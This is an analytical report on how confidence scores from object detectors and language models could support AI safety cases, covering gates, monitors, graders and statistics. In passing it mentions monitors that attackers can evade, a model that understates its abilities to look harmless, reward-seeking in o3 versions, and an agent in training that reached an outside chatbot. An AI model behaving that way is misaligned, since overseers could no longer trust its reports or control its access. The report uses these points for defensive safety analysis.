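Some models may not give a confidence rating. In a small pilot with three prompts, Ferdous got a usable rating from SmolVLM in only one of five attempts. A conventional detector takes no prompt and attaches a score to every box. This difference may shrink as detectors change. Grounding DINO, which Zhao and colleagues used to locate objects, searches for whatever a text describes, so its scores could also depend on the wording.

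A language model's stated confidence can differ from its internal, token-level confidence. Ordinary detectors have no close equivalent to this split, because their scores come directly from the network's output. The size of the split varies among vision-language models. On POPE's random questions, Zhao and colleagues measured a rank correlation between internal and stated confidence of 0.78 for InternVL2 but only 0.06 for Qwen-VL. Developers therefore cannot assume that a result for token-level confidence also holds for stated confidence, or that a split in one model will appear in another.

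Training incentives also differ. An ordinary detector's training compares its boxes with labelled ones. Bad labels or a badly chosen training objective can distort the scores, but there is no grader who could be swayed by a confident tone. Language models often learn from people's preferences, and Borszukovszki and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that people reward confident-sounding answers. The reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues found in versions of o3 would be a more serious problem. A car maker that replaced a detector with a vision-language model would take on these risks even if the camera and the road stayed the same.

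### Describing the conditions of use

Engineers can describe much of a detector's intended use in physical terms, such as the camera, the types of road, the weather and the amount of light, and then collect labelled images for each combination. The list is never complete, but testers can sample from it. The benchmark that Borszukovszki and colleagues used, for example, defines 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity.

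General-purpose language models have no agreed list of this kind. Developers can sort tasks by subject, language or length, but none of these reliably indicates whether a task is hard for a particular model. In Michael and colleagues' study, GPT-4o failed on most of the law school logic puzzles, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost all of them. A calibration result for "logic puzzles" would therefore describe confidence on hard tasks for GPT-4o but on easy ones for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

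Specifying physical conditions is not enough for vision-language models either. In Mammen and colleagues' tests on NuScenes-QA-mini, glare lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by almost 13 points. On questions from French driving theory tests, its accuracy rose under glare, from 55.8% to 56.4%. Those questions also draw on knowledge of driving, so a model can sometimes answer them without seeing the scene clearly. The two sets of questions also came with different images and answer formats, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the question. It still suggests that testers need to specify both the image condition and the questions people will ask.

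### Where detectors are the worse case

Omissions are a more serious problem for detectors than for vision-language models, because a pedestrian the detector misses does not appear in its output and so has no confidence score. A person can ask a vision-language model whether there is a pedestrian in the road and get a "no" with a confidence number. That number may be unreliable, but testers can measure how unreliable it is and try to improve it. This approach is harder to use in a moving car, where the software would have to query the model about every kind of obstacle in time to brake.

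Detectors have a fixed list of classes, so one trained only on traffic objects has no label for a sheep. A vision-language model can name the sheep without special training on road scenes.

A correct output is also harder to define for detectors, because it depends on how closely a box has to fit the object. Küppers and colleagues' results for Faster R-CNN changed greatly with that cut-off. A language model's answer to a multiple-choice question is either right or wrong, but open-ended answers raise a similar problem because a human or automatic grader has to decide which are correct.

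### What follows from statistics alone

Three of the shared patterns would appear in any system that attaches scores to its outputs: omissions get no score, averages can hide differences between subgroups, and different metrics can rank the same systems differently. These patterns can appear in both fields even if the models share no internal mechanism.

Statistics can also produce overconfidence on hard tasks. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 50% of hard ones, and meets equal numbers of each. It has a rough sense of difficulty that is correct 75% of the time. Among the questions that seem easy, it is right on

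0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%

and among those that seem hard, it is right on

0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 50% = 60%

Suppose a language model states 60% confidence on some questions and 80% on the rest, and is right at those rates. It is perfectly calibrated over the whole set. But if three quarters of the hard questions get 60% and the rest get 80%, its average confidence on hard questions is 65%. It answers only 50% of them correctly, so its confidence is 15 points too high. On easy questions, it averages 75% confidence but answers 90% correctly, so its confidence is 15 points too low. A detector with an imperfect sense of which objects are hard to identify would show the same pattern.

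This calculation cannot explain all the overconfidence in language models, and two results point to a problem with the models themselves. In the calculation, average confidence over the whole set equals accuracy, but Kaddour and colleagues' coding agents overestimated their success by an average of at least 20 points over all the tasks. In LifeEval, each question states the permitted error, which largely determines its difficulty, but the chat models adjusted their confidence too little in response.

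Old corrections fail for more than one reason. A drop in accuracy explains much of the failure in language models. It does not explain why Kuzucu and colleagues' correction for an object detector helped on corrupted images but not on photographs from another collection, since the detector did about equally badly on both. The causes may therefore differ between the two fields.

The similarity is weakest for near-familiar inputs, which the two kinds of model may miss for different reasons. Oksuz and colleagues' detectors flagged an image when they produced no confident boxes, so a few familiar objects could hide an unfamiliar one. A vision-language model may report a fork that is not there because forks and plates often appear together in its training data. Checking each part of the image separately could fix the first problem but would not necessarily help with the second.

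## Where could a confidence number enter a safety case?

The harm from an inflated confidence number depends on where a safety case uses it. An inflated score used to choose which answers a person checks can let individual bad answers through. An inflated probability attached to a claim in the safety argument can affect the decision to release the whole system.

### Five uses for the number

A developer could use a model's confidence in at least five ways. The example claims in the table are invented.

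| Use | Example claim | If the number is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Run-time gate | The agent wrongly deletes data in at most 1 in 10,000 jobs, because a person checks every job where its confidence is below 95% | Faulty jobs skip the check |
| Monitor score | The monitor stops 99% of requests for help with biological weapons | A harmful request that the monitor confidently rates as harmless gets through |
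| Test grader | The model gave harmful help in at most 0.5% of 10,000 test conversations, according to a grading model | Nobody rechecks the wrong grades, and the measured failure rate is wrong |
| Self-forecast | The model would refuse to help with an attack 99.9% of the time, by its own estimate | Developers leave out tests or safeguards that they need |
| Claim probability | A model puts the probability that attackers would gain no significant help at 98% | The argument looks stronger than its evidence |

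A run-time gate works much like a detector's confidence threshold, because the model rates its own output. Suppose an agent does 10,000 jobs and gets 200 wrong. If a person reviews only the jobs below 95% confidence and the agent's numbers are inflated, most of the mistakes go through unreviewed because few jobs fall below the threshold. The developer could instead ask for a review of the 1,000 jobs with the lowest confidence. Uniform inflation then does no harm, but the safety claim depends entirely on discrimination, which is how well the confidence separates wrong jobs from right ones. If it ranks jobs no better than chance, the reviewer will see only about 20 of the 200 mistakes. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were close to chance.

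A monitor rates something it didn't produce, such as a user's request or another model's action. Its score doesn't have to be a probability, because the claim in the table requires only that 99% of the requests it covers score above the alarm threshold. The developer can test this on labelled requests without checking calibration. The result is less useful if attackers can search for wording that scores low. A second check on doubtful cases may not help either, because the injection detectors in Biswas's tests averaged at least 99% confidence on the attacks they missed.

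An overconfident grading model makes a safety case's test results unreliable. Suppose 80 of the 10,000 test conversations contain harmful help. The grading model flags 40 and passes the other 40 with 99% confidence. The measured failure rate is 0.4%, so the claim that the rate is at most 0.5% seems to hold, although the true rate is 0.8%. People who recheck only the low-confidence grades will miss all 40 mistakes.

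When a model forecasts its own performance, whether an overestimate or an underestimate is dangerous depends on the safety claim. If the claim is that the model lacks skill at cyberattacks, overestimating that skill is the safer error because it makes the claim harder to argue, and underestimating it is dangerous. For claims about reliability or good behaviour, an overestimate is dangerous because it hides the risk. A model with a reason to look harmless would have a reason to understate its abilities and overstate its obedience.

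### Perception safety cases built from counted errors

Published methods for assuring perception in cars give a model's own confidence a limited role. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) lists seven sources of uncertainty. Developers may define "pedestrian" too loosely, collect too few kinds of scene, or label images wrongly. The pedestrian may be far away or half hidden, and the sensor may be poor or badly placed. The model may have learned the wrong thing, and road conditions may differ from those in the training data.

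Czarnecki and Salay assign run-time confidence measures to only one of these sources, the uncertainty about what the model has learned. They suggest a separate novelty detector for unfamiliar roads, and checks on labels, sensors and test scenes for most of the rest. A high confidence score therefore doesn't address most of the sources they list.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) presents a safety case template that does not use the detector's confidence score. Its top-level claim is an upper limit on the probability that a perception error causes a crash. The template splits this claim by hazardous situation and multiplies three numbers for each: how often the situation arises, how often the detector makes a dangerous series of errors in it, and how often such a series ends in a crash.

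The worked example is a car approaching a stopped vehicle. A laser-based detector called PointPillars processes ten frames per second. The car's tracking software drops an object only after nine missed frames in a row, and a collision becomes unavoidable only if the car then fails to brake for another five frames. An unavoidable collision therefore requires the detector to miss the vehicle in at least 14 of up to 55 frames.

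Salay and colleagues measured how often the detector missed the vehicle ahead. It did so in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. To allow for sampling error, they used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval:

upper bound = m + 2.58 × √(m × (1 − m) ÷ N)

Here m is the measured miss rate and N is the number of frames. The bound is 6.7% for ordinary scenes but 11.0% for crowded ones, because the crowded sample is small. If misses are independent, these bounds limit the chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames to 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 485 in crowded ones. Using the measured rate of 4.5% instead of the bound would make the figure for crowded scenes about 1 in 10 million. Crowded scenes make up about 4% of the data but contribute almost 90% of the final risk estimate, mainly because the researchers had so few of them.

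The final limit is about one crash in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assume one approach every 500 metres, so the limit would permit a crash every 5,000 kilometres. That is far too weak for a real car, although some of their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. But they also assume that misses are independent, which is optimistic. They concede that a detector that misses an unusual-looking car once will probably keep missing it, which makes 14 misses much more likely. They leave a systematic treatment of confidence in the template's claims to future work.

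### Letting uncertainty change what the vehicle does

A run-time estimate plays a larger part in the designs from *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022). The paper's example is a vehicle that follows another at a short distance. The safe gap depends on how hard the leading vehicle can brake, which depends on its tyres' grip on the road. A machine-learning model estimates this grip as a friction coefficient.

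The dangerous mistake is to estimate the friction coefficient too low. At 20 metres per second, a vehicle whose braking depends only on tyre grip stops in about 41 metres if the coefficient is 0.5, but in about 20 metres if it is 1.0. If the model estimates 0.5 and the true value is 1.0, the vehicle behind will leave a gap about 20 metres too short.

The simplest of their four designs, the uncertainty supervisor, compares the uncertainty of the estimate with a fixed limit. If the uncertainty is too high, the supervisor replaces the estimate with the highest friction the leading vehicle could encounter. This makes the gap longer than necessary but keeps it safe. An adaptive version changes the limit with the situation, because a collision at low speed does less damage. Groß and colleagues cite a warning in the car safety standard ISO 26262 against dividing situations so finely that it weakens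 the safety requirements.

The other two designs use the uncertainty of every possible friction value to choose a value cautious enough to meet the limit, which may be fixed or adaptive. The vehicle can then use a moderately cautious gap where the supervisor would switch straight to the worst case.

All four designs need an uncertainty estimate that engineers can defend. Groß and colleagues define certainty as a lower bound, at a stated confidence level, on the probability that an output is correct. An uncertainty wrapper, a component that developers add around an existing model, can supply this bound. For example, if a model was right in 95 of 100 comparable test cases, the certainty at a 95% confidence level is only about 90%. With fewer test cases, the bound would be lower and the supervisor would use the worst-case value more often. A raw confidence score of 0.95 lacks this safeguard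 because it doesn't depend on how many cases developers have tested.

Groß and colleagues' approach also depends on having a safe default. A longer gap makes a convoy somewhat less efficient but does not endanger anyone. An AI agent often has no such default. Stopping halfway through a change to a database may cause damage, and handing the job to a person helps only if that person has the time and skill to take over.

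### A separate estimate for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, start from counts of correct and missed detections, as Salay and colleagues do, but keep a separate estimate for each combination of conditions and update it as new data arrive. They propose collecting such data by running a detector in shadow mode, in which it processes real scenes without controlling the car. For each situation, they calculate

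estimated recall = (found + W × a) ÷ (found + missed + W)

uncertainty = W ÷ (found + missed + W)

The starting assumption about recall is a, and W is its weight. With a = 0.5 and W = 2, the assumption counts as much as two observations, one detection and one miss. The table shows the results for YOLOv12 detecting people in driving images.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
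|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure doesn't show the poor result in fog. An engineer who sees the separate estimates can keep the car off the road in fog at dawn and dusk, or collect more images in those conditions before deciding. Those 22 observations are too few for a precise estimate, but they are a good reason not to apply the overall figure to fog.

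With very little data, the starting assumption, a, determines most of the result. The test images contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The estimated recall for such trucks is 33%, but it would be 60% if a were 0.9. A safety case that used either number without its uncertainty of 0.67 would be misleading.

CUBICS also depends on sorting observations into the right situations. Suppose the software mistakenly records 1% of the people from clear days, about 42, as fog observations. The estimated recall in fog then rises from 25% to about 50%, while the uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030. This calculation suggests that for rare situations, such errors can both blur the differences between situations and produce falsely precise estimates. Herd and colleagues conclude from their own tests that the errors mainly blur the differences and do not produce false precision.

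None of these methods uses a detector's raw score as evidence that the detector is safe. Groß and colleagues use a run-time estimate to choose between the model's output and a cautious alternative, but only if a justified bound supports the estimate. Both Salay and colleagues and Herd and colleagues base their claims on counted errors, so someone has to establish what was in each scene.

### Confidence in an argument

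In safety cases for frontier AI, "confidence" also means how sure a decision-maker can be that the case's top-level claim is true. A typical top-level claim is that deploying a system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examine this kind of confidence in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*.

One paper applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to a published template for arguing that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. Assessors check whether the argument is logically valid and how strongly the evidence supports it. They and outsiders brought in to find flaws also look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the case. The developer then changes the system or the argument to remove these doubts, and the assessors consider the remaining risks.

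Assessors can also give each basic claim a probability and combine the results. Barrett and colleagues tried two formulas:

product: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

sum of doubts: 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

Multiplying the confidences in the individual claims gives the correct overall confidence if the claims are independent. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 is more cautious, and gives a lower limit even if they are not. For a seven-part fragment of the cyber argument, both formulas required about 99.3% confidence in every part to reach 95% overall. Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be very hard to achieve, especially for claims about the future, though they note that several different arguments for the same claim might ease the requirement. A complete safety case would have many more parts, and with 50, each would need about 99.9%.

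Small errors in the confidence assigned to each claim add up quickly. If an argument needs all seven of its independent claims to be true, and assessors assign each claim 99.3% confidence when it deserves only 95%, they will report 95% confidence in the whole argument when they should report 70%.

Assessors might get these probabilities from a language model. Barrett and colleagues propose a variation of the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting expert judgements, in which language models replace the experts. They argue that this is reproducible and potentially more transparent than asking people, whose reasoning may be hard to inspect.

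Reproducible estimates can still be wrong in the same way every time. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, when models from three companies made the same prediction, it was usually wrong, so agreement among several language models is weak evidence for a claim's probability. Barrett and colleagues recommend investigating the method further. They find that its main benefit comes from the work of producing estimates, which can improve a safety case even if the numbers are hard to defend.

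### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

Barrett and colleagues explain assessors' confidence using the example of a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day. If the forecaster's past predictions of sun were right 19 times out of 20, the forecaster can have 95% confidence in the new one. This figure describes the reliability of the forecasting process and is separate from any probability the forecast itself may contain.

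A safety case for a monitor could contain three confidence numbers. The monitor may report 99% confidence that a particular message is harmless. The developer may claim that the monitor misses at most 1% of attacks. Assessors may be 90% confident that this claim is true. The developer's claim can be correct even if the monitor's reported confidence is badly calibrated, because the miss rate depends only on which attacks fall on the wrong side of the monitor's threshold.

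The evidence for these numbers also differs. Developers can check the monitor's confidence against thousands of labelled messages, and its miss rate against labelled attacks. Checking the assessors' confidence would require a record of many earlier safety cases and how those systems turned out. Frontier AI has little such history, whereas weather forecasters get a new result every day. When a language model supplies the probability for a safety claim, its stated confidence becomes part of the assessors' confidence. Good calibration on exam questions would not show that the model is reliable in this role.

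A developer can also weaken a claim so that assessors can be more confident in it. The claim that a system poses no cyber risk is strong but hard to support. Assessors might have more confidence in a limit on the probability of damage above a stated amount. For such a limit, Barrett and colleagues report that the creators of Assurance 2.0 recommend putting the probability in the claim and arguing for it directly. Developers of cars and aircraft can also justify a probability by following a standard that specifies how much assurance each level of risk requires, but Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no such standard.

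### Numbers cannot replace the missing argument

Barrett and colleagues use a cyber template that Feakins and colleagues criticise for leaving out an argument. Adding a probability to the template's claim that the AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks would not supply that argument. If assessors or a language model gave the claim 99%, a reader would still not know why the test results rule out new kinds of attack, and the number could make the missing argument harder to notice.

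Feakins and colleagues also object that frontier AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and that tests such as simulated bird strikes are only part of the case. They want AI developers to identify hazards before training and record how each later decision reduces them.

This objection applies strongly to self-forecasts. A developer who asks a finished model how likely it is to misbehave gets one more piece of evidence from the end of development, but the answer does not show that anyone chose the training data or the reward with that hazard in mind. A run-time gate is less open to this objection if engineers design it early, together with the response to a low score and the plan for monitoring the gate after release.

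Greenblatt argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Both sides agree that a persuasive document written just before release can be misleading. An impressive probability on its first page would make it more misleading.

### What developers' documents rely on

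OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the evidence the company uses to assess severe risks, including tests of models, outside research, expert advice, experience with other released models, monitoring after release and investigations of incidents. OpenAI estimates both the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It decides whether a model has reached a risk threshold by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

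The list does not include a model's own confidence. The framework also contains two reasons to be cautious about self-forecasts. First, the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities counts only as a lower limit, so by the same logic a model's low estimate of its own abilities would not show that it is harmless. Second, even the lowest of the framework's three levels for loss of control includes models that may subtly underperform when instructed to.

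When OpenAI (2026) published the framework in May, it said that its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks. The rules may soon change again, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting them after an unreleased model gained access to outside systems. In September, OpenAI acknowledged that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

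OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes layers of protection: training models to behave as intended, restricting what they can access, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. A Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes safeguards that resemble a monitor and a run-time gate. Classifiers screen for requests that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. For employees who use the coding tool Codex, a system called Auto-Review flags model actions that may be risky and returns them to the user.

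Auto-Review responds to the risk of an action, which is different from the model's confidence that the action is correct. An agent could be 99% sure that deleting a folder is correct, and the deletion could still be risky enough to need a person's approval. The news summary does not mention confidence scores, although it could easily have left out how the classifiers' thresholds are set.

A safety case has to cover more than a monitor's score, as an incident in the summary shows. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but staff took 2.5 hours to stop the job. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A claim that monitoring prevents harm would have to account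 for the time people need to decide to give that order.

Neither the governance framework's list of evidence nor the news summary of the November document includes a model's reported confidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* also relies on other kinds of evidence for its claim about unnoticed misalignment, but that is only one of its eight claims. Anthropic and Google DeepMind may use model-reported confidence elsewhere in their risk reports and system cards.

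## What evidence would justify relying on the number?

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. The agent states its confidence in each payment, and the software uses that number as a run-time gate, sending the money without human review if the confidence is at least 99.9%. The safety case claims that at most 1 in 1,000 of these automatic payments is wrong. The main evidence for this claim is a count of wrong payments.

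### How many cases the claim needs

The simplest test is to check a sample of automatic payments and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance that n independent payments were all right would be 0.999ⁿ. The developer needs enough payments to bring that chance down to 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 payments without an error therefore support the claim with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the claimed rate gives the approximate number of cases needed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure for tests of harmful outputs, along with 299 cases for a rate of 1 in 100 and 299,572 for 1 in 100,000. If a clerk needs ten minutes to check a payment, checking 3,000 takes 500 hours. Checking 300,000 would take one person almost 30 years.

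A small test without failures is weak evidence that a system rarely fails. Kaur calculates that 520 cases without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 174. A system that fails once in 1,000 cases would pass such a test 59% of the time.

The gate's true error rate also has to be much lower than the claimed rate for it to pass reliably. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, the gate has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 payments without an error. For a 90% chance, the true rate would have to be about 1 in 28,000. A single error doesn't refute the claim, but it raises the number of payments needed to about 4,740.

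Earlier evidence can reduce these numbers. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, describe a method that combines road tests of self-driving cars with what engineers already had reason to believe about the failure rate. The reduction can be large, but assessors must first accept the earlier belief.

The calculation also requires independent cases, and invoices from the same supplier tend to go wrong together. Kaur uses a standard approximation for the number of independent cases that a grouped sample is worth:

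effective cases = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the average number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. If the 3,000 invoices come from 120 suppliers, with 25 invoices each and a correlation of 0.1, they count as only about 880 independent invoices.

In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) set a limit on the uncertainty of each detection from a laser-based car detector, discarded detections above it, and tested whether the share of wrong detections among the rest stayed within a target. When they counted every frame as an independent case, 168 of 240 tests gave a clear answer. But frames recorded half a second apart show nearly the same scene, and when they counted each continuous recording as one case, only 5 of the 240 tests gave a clear answer. By their formula, a target of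 1% needs about 300 recordings to choose the limit and 370 to test it. One of their two datasets had 68 recordings for choosing the limit and 67 for testing it.

### A new kind of invoice

Now suppose that the gate passes its test, and the company then buys a foreign business whose invoices use another format. These invoices soon make up 5% of the automatic payments, and the agent gets 30% of them wrong while still reporting at least 99.9% confidence. The overall error rate is

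0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 30% ≈ 1.6%

This is sixteen times the claimed limit, although nothing has changed for the old invoices. Even if the agent made no mistakes on the old ones, the claim would hold only if the new kind made up fewer than 1 in 300 automatic payments. An attacker could also send invoices of the new kind on purpose.

The 3,000 test cases don't protect against this because they included no invoices of the new kind. Kaur argues more generally that a test with no failures puts no limit on failures in use unless the developer can show that the test inputs are like the inputs in use. Often they are not alike. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This comparison covers only ordinary use, so the test prompts could still resemble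 real attacks. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) also notes that existing test cases often do not follow the mix expected in operation, and that collecting enough labelled data is usually very time-consuming.

A good ranking does not rule out the problem either. Patel and Jung chose an uncertainty limit in clear weather that kept the average share of wrong detections below 10%, then used it in rain. The share rose from 9% to 17% because wrong detections had become more common, even though the AUROC, which measures the ranking, rose slightly from 0.844 to 0.856. The analysis treats frames as independent, so the result is more useful as an example of the danger than as an estimate of its size.

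### Why a low calibration error is not enough

The ECE averages over all outputs, but the claim concerns only those that pass the gate. Suppose the agent processes 10,000 invoices and gives 3,000 of them a confidence of 99.9%. Thirty of these are wrong, which is 1%, or ten times the limit. If the agent is perfectly calibrated on the other 7,000, its ECE is

0.3 × |0.990 − 0.999| = 0.0027

This would count as excellent calibration in almost any report. Conversely, if only 3 of the 3,000 automatic payments are wrong, and the agent states 50% confidence in the other 7,000 but gets 95% of them right, its ECE is about 0.32. The gate would send far too many good payments to a clerk, but its error rate would match the claim.

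Checking that a model's reported 99.9% confidence is accurate takes about as many test cases as showing directly that the model is right 99.9% of the time, so a developer cannot use the reported number to avoid that testing.

### Uses that need less evidence

The company could use the confidence number to decide which payments a clerk checks first. For that, the number only has to rank payments better than chance. If about a third of an agent's jobs fail, 100 labelled jobs are usually enough to show that an AUROC of 0.70 is not luck. If 2% fail, the developer needs well over 1,000 jobs to collect a similar number of failures.

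A still weaker use is to add checks when confidence is low but not remove any when it is high. If clerks already review every payment above €10,000, the software could also send them smaller payments for which it reports low confidence. A worthless confidence number would waste some of their time but would not let through any payment they would otherwise have caught. The main risk is that clerks start to trust payments the software did not flag.

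The number could also serve as one of several layers. If the gate and a separate check each miss 1% of wrong payments, and their misses are independent, together they miss 1 in 10,000. But if the second check misses half of the wrong payments that the gate missed, together they miss 1 in 200. The developer therefore has to test the second check on the gate's misses, since testing each layer separately doesn't show how much their misses overlap.

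### Ranking agents' work

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) supports the weaker uses better than the gate. Matsnev asked five models to state their confidence at every step of shopping, household and website tasks. GPT-5.1 was overconfident in every setting, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66. Matsnev concludes that such scores are useful for ranking but are not probabilities unless recalibrated.

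Some of the apparent ranking ability came from the length of the attempts. On the household tasks, a score based on the product of GPT-5.1's stated confidence at every step had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. When Matsnev replaced the stated confidence with random numbers, the AUROC was 0.92 to 0.94. Failed attempts took more steps, so the score mostly measured length. Lin and colleagues also found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline using only the step number.

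Training can make a model's reported confidence a better predictor of success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) used rewards to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at each step how likely the whole job was to succeed. On recorded attempts in three simulated environments, the AUROC of this confidence rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. The 10% of steps with the highest confidence led to success about 4.3 times as often as the average step. However, step number and output length alone still gave a higher AUROC than the trained confidence in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed their influence, the trained confidence had an AUROC of 0.63–0.81, so it contained some information that step number and output length did not.

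In a live version of the household tasks, similar training cut the ECE from 0.42 to less than 0.12. But even an average error of a few percentage points is far too large for a limit of 1 in 1,000.

Accurate confidence at each step is not enough to determine how often an agent will complete a whole job without a mistake. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps per job, states 99% confidence in each, and is right 99% of the time. It completes 61% of jobs without a mistake if its mistakes are independent, but up to 99% if they all fall in the same few jobs. Lin and colleagues show that calibration over steps does not imply calibration over jobs, and they found that errors within a job were correlated in practice.

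### A score that punishes confident mistakes

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose a measure for people who use confidence to decide whether to accept an answer. It is called the Behavioral Alignment Score, or BAS. A user with threshold t accepts an answer if the stated confidence s is at least t. As in RiskEval, a right answer earns 1 point and a rejected one scores zero, while a wrong one costs t ÷ (1 − t). Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

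score for a right answer = s

score for a wrong answer = s + ln(1 − s)

A wrong answer loses 0.19 points when the model states 50% confidence, 1.40 at 90% and 5.91 at 99.9%, while a right answer gains at most 1 point. A model gets the highest expected score by stating its true chance of being right.

The Brier score penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally, but BAS penalizes overconfidence more. Wu and colleagues give the example of two models that each answer one question correctly and one incorrectly. The first reports 99.9% confidence in both answers, and the second reports 0.1%. Both models have a Brier score of 0.50, but the first has a BAS of −2.45 and the second has a BAS of almost zero.

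In tests of 12 models, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had nearly the same ECE on the obscure facts in SimpleQA, at 68.1% and 68.8%. Llama's BAS was lower, at −2.97 compared with −1.26, because more of its wrong answers had confidence close to 100%. A user who rejected every answer would score zero, which is better than the result of trusting either model's confidence. All 12 models scored below zero on SimpleQA, but none did on medical exam questions.

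Recalibration on similar questions raised Llama's BAS on SimpleQA to 0.02. This removed the harm, but a score so close to zero means the answers were still of little use to anyone who needed high confidence.

For safety-critical settings, Wu and colleagues also offer a version of BAS that gives more weight to high thresholds. It lowers GPT-4o's score on competition maths from −5.06 to −13.61. BAS can help a developer choose between models for a gate, but it averages over many thresholds, so it cannot show that the error rate above a particular threshold stays below 1 in 1,000.

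### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction uses a model's scores to build a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate. Suppose the agent must also book each invoice to one of 20 accounts. The developer takes 99 invoices with known accounts and gives each one a strangeness score, for example 1 minus the agent's confidence in the right account. The 95th smallest score is the cut-off. For a new invoice, the software lists every account whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

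If the new invoice is exchangeable with the other 99, the right account will be on the list at least 95% of the time. Exchangeable means that every order of the 100 invoices is equally likely, so the new invoice's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 and has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. This guarantee holds even if the agent's confidence is badly calibrated, although poor confidence estimates make the lists longer.

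An invoice in a new format is not exchangeable with the old ones, so the guarantee does not apply to it. A similar guarantee failed for Taylor and colleagues' detector when they set its threshold on clear days and used it at night.

Bloomfield and colleagues stress that the 95% describes confidence in the procedure rather than in any one answer. The error rate can therefore be higher than 5% among the answers that a gate accepts. Suppose the software processes 1,000 invoices and automatically books only the 400 whose lists contain a single account. The guarantee allows about 50 of the 1,000 lists to miss the right account. If 40 of those are single-account lists, 10% of the automatic bookings are wrong.

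Patel and Jung use Learn then Test, a method that directly limits the error rate among accepted outputs. The developer starts with the strictest threshold, tests whether its error rate is within the limit, and moves to looser thresholds until one fails. The developer then uses the last threshold that passed. This procedure prevents a developer from trying many thresholds and keeping one that passed by luck, but it assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the test data.

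A strict threshold can also meet a target by accepting very few outputs. When Patel and Jung applied thresholds to new conditions, the ones that still met the 1% limit kept at most 29% of the correct detections.

### The arguments for and against reliance

People who favour using the number point out that human experts can be badly calibrated too, and companies still let them approve payments. On Confidence Bench, a volunteer with internet access had about the same Brier score as the best models. Critics reply that one clerk's bad habit affects only that clerk's payments, whereas a model repeats the same mistake in every copy. The comparison is still a good reason to test the gate and the clerks on the same invoices. If the clerks approve 1 wrong payment in 200, a gate that approves 1 in 500 would be an improvement, even though it doesn't meet the stricter claim.

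Supporters also argue that calibration can be tested and that ignoring the number throws away information. If 10,000 payments include 200 errors, and the confidence scores are bell-shaped with an AUROC of 0.70, a clerk who checks the 1,000 lowest-confidence payments would find almost 60 errors, compared with about 20 in a random selection of the same size. This is a good reason to use confidence to rank payments for checking, but it does not justify leaving the other 9,000 unchecked, since about 140 errors remain among them.

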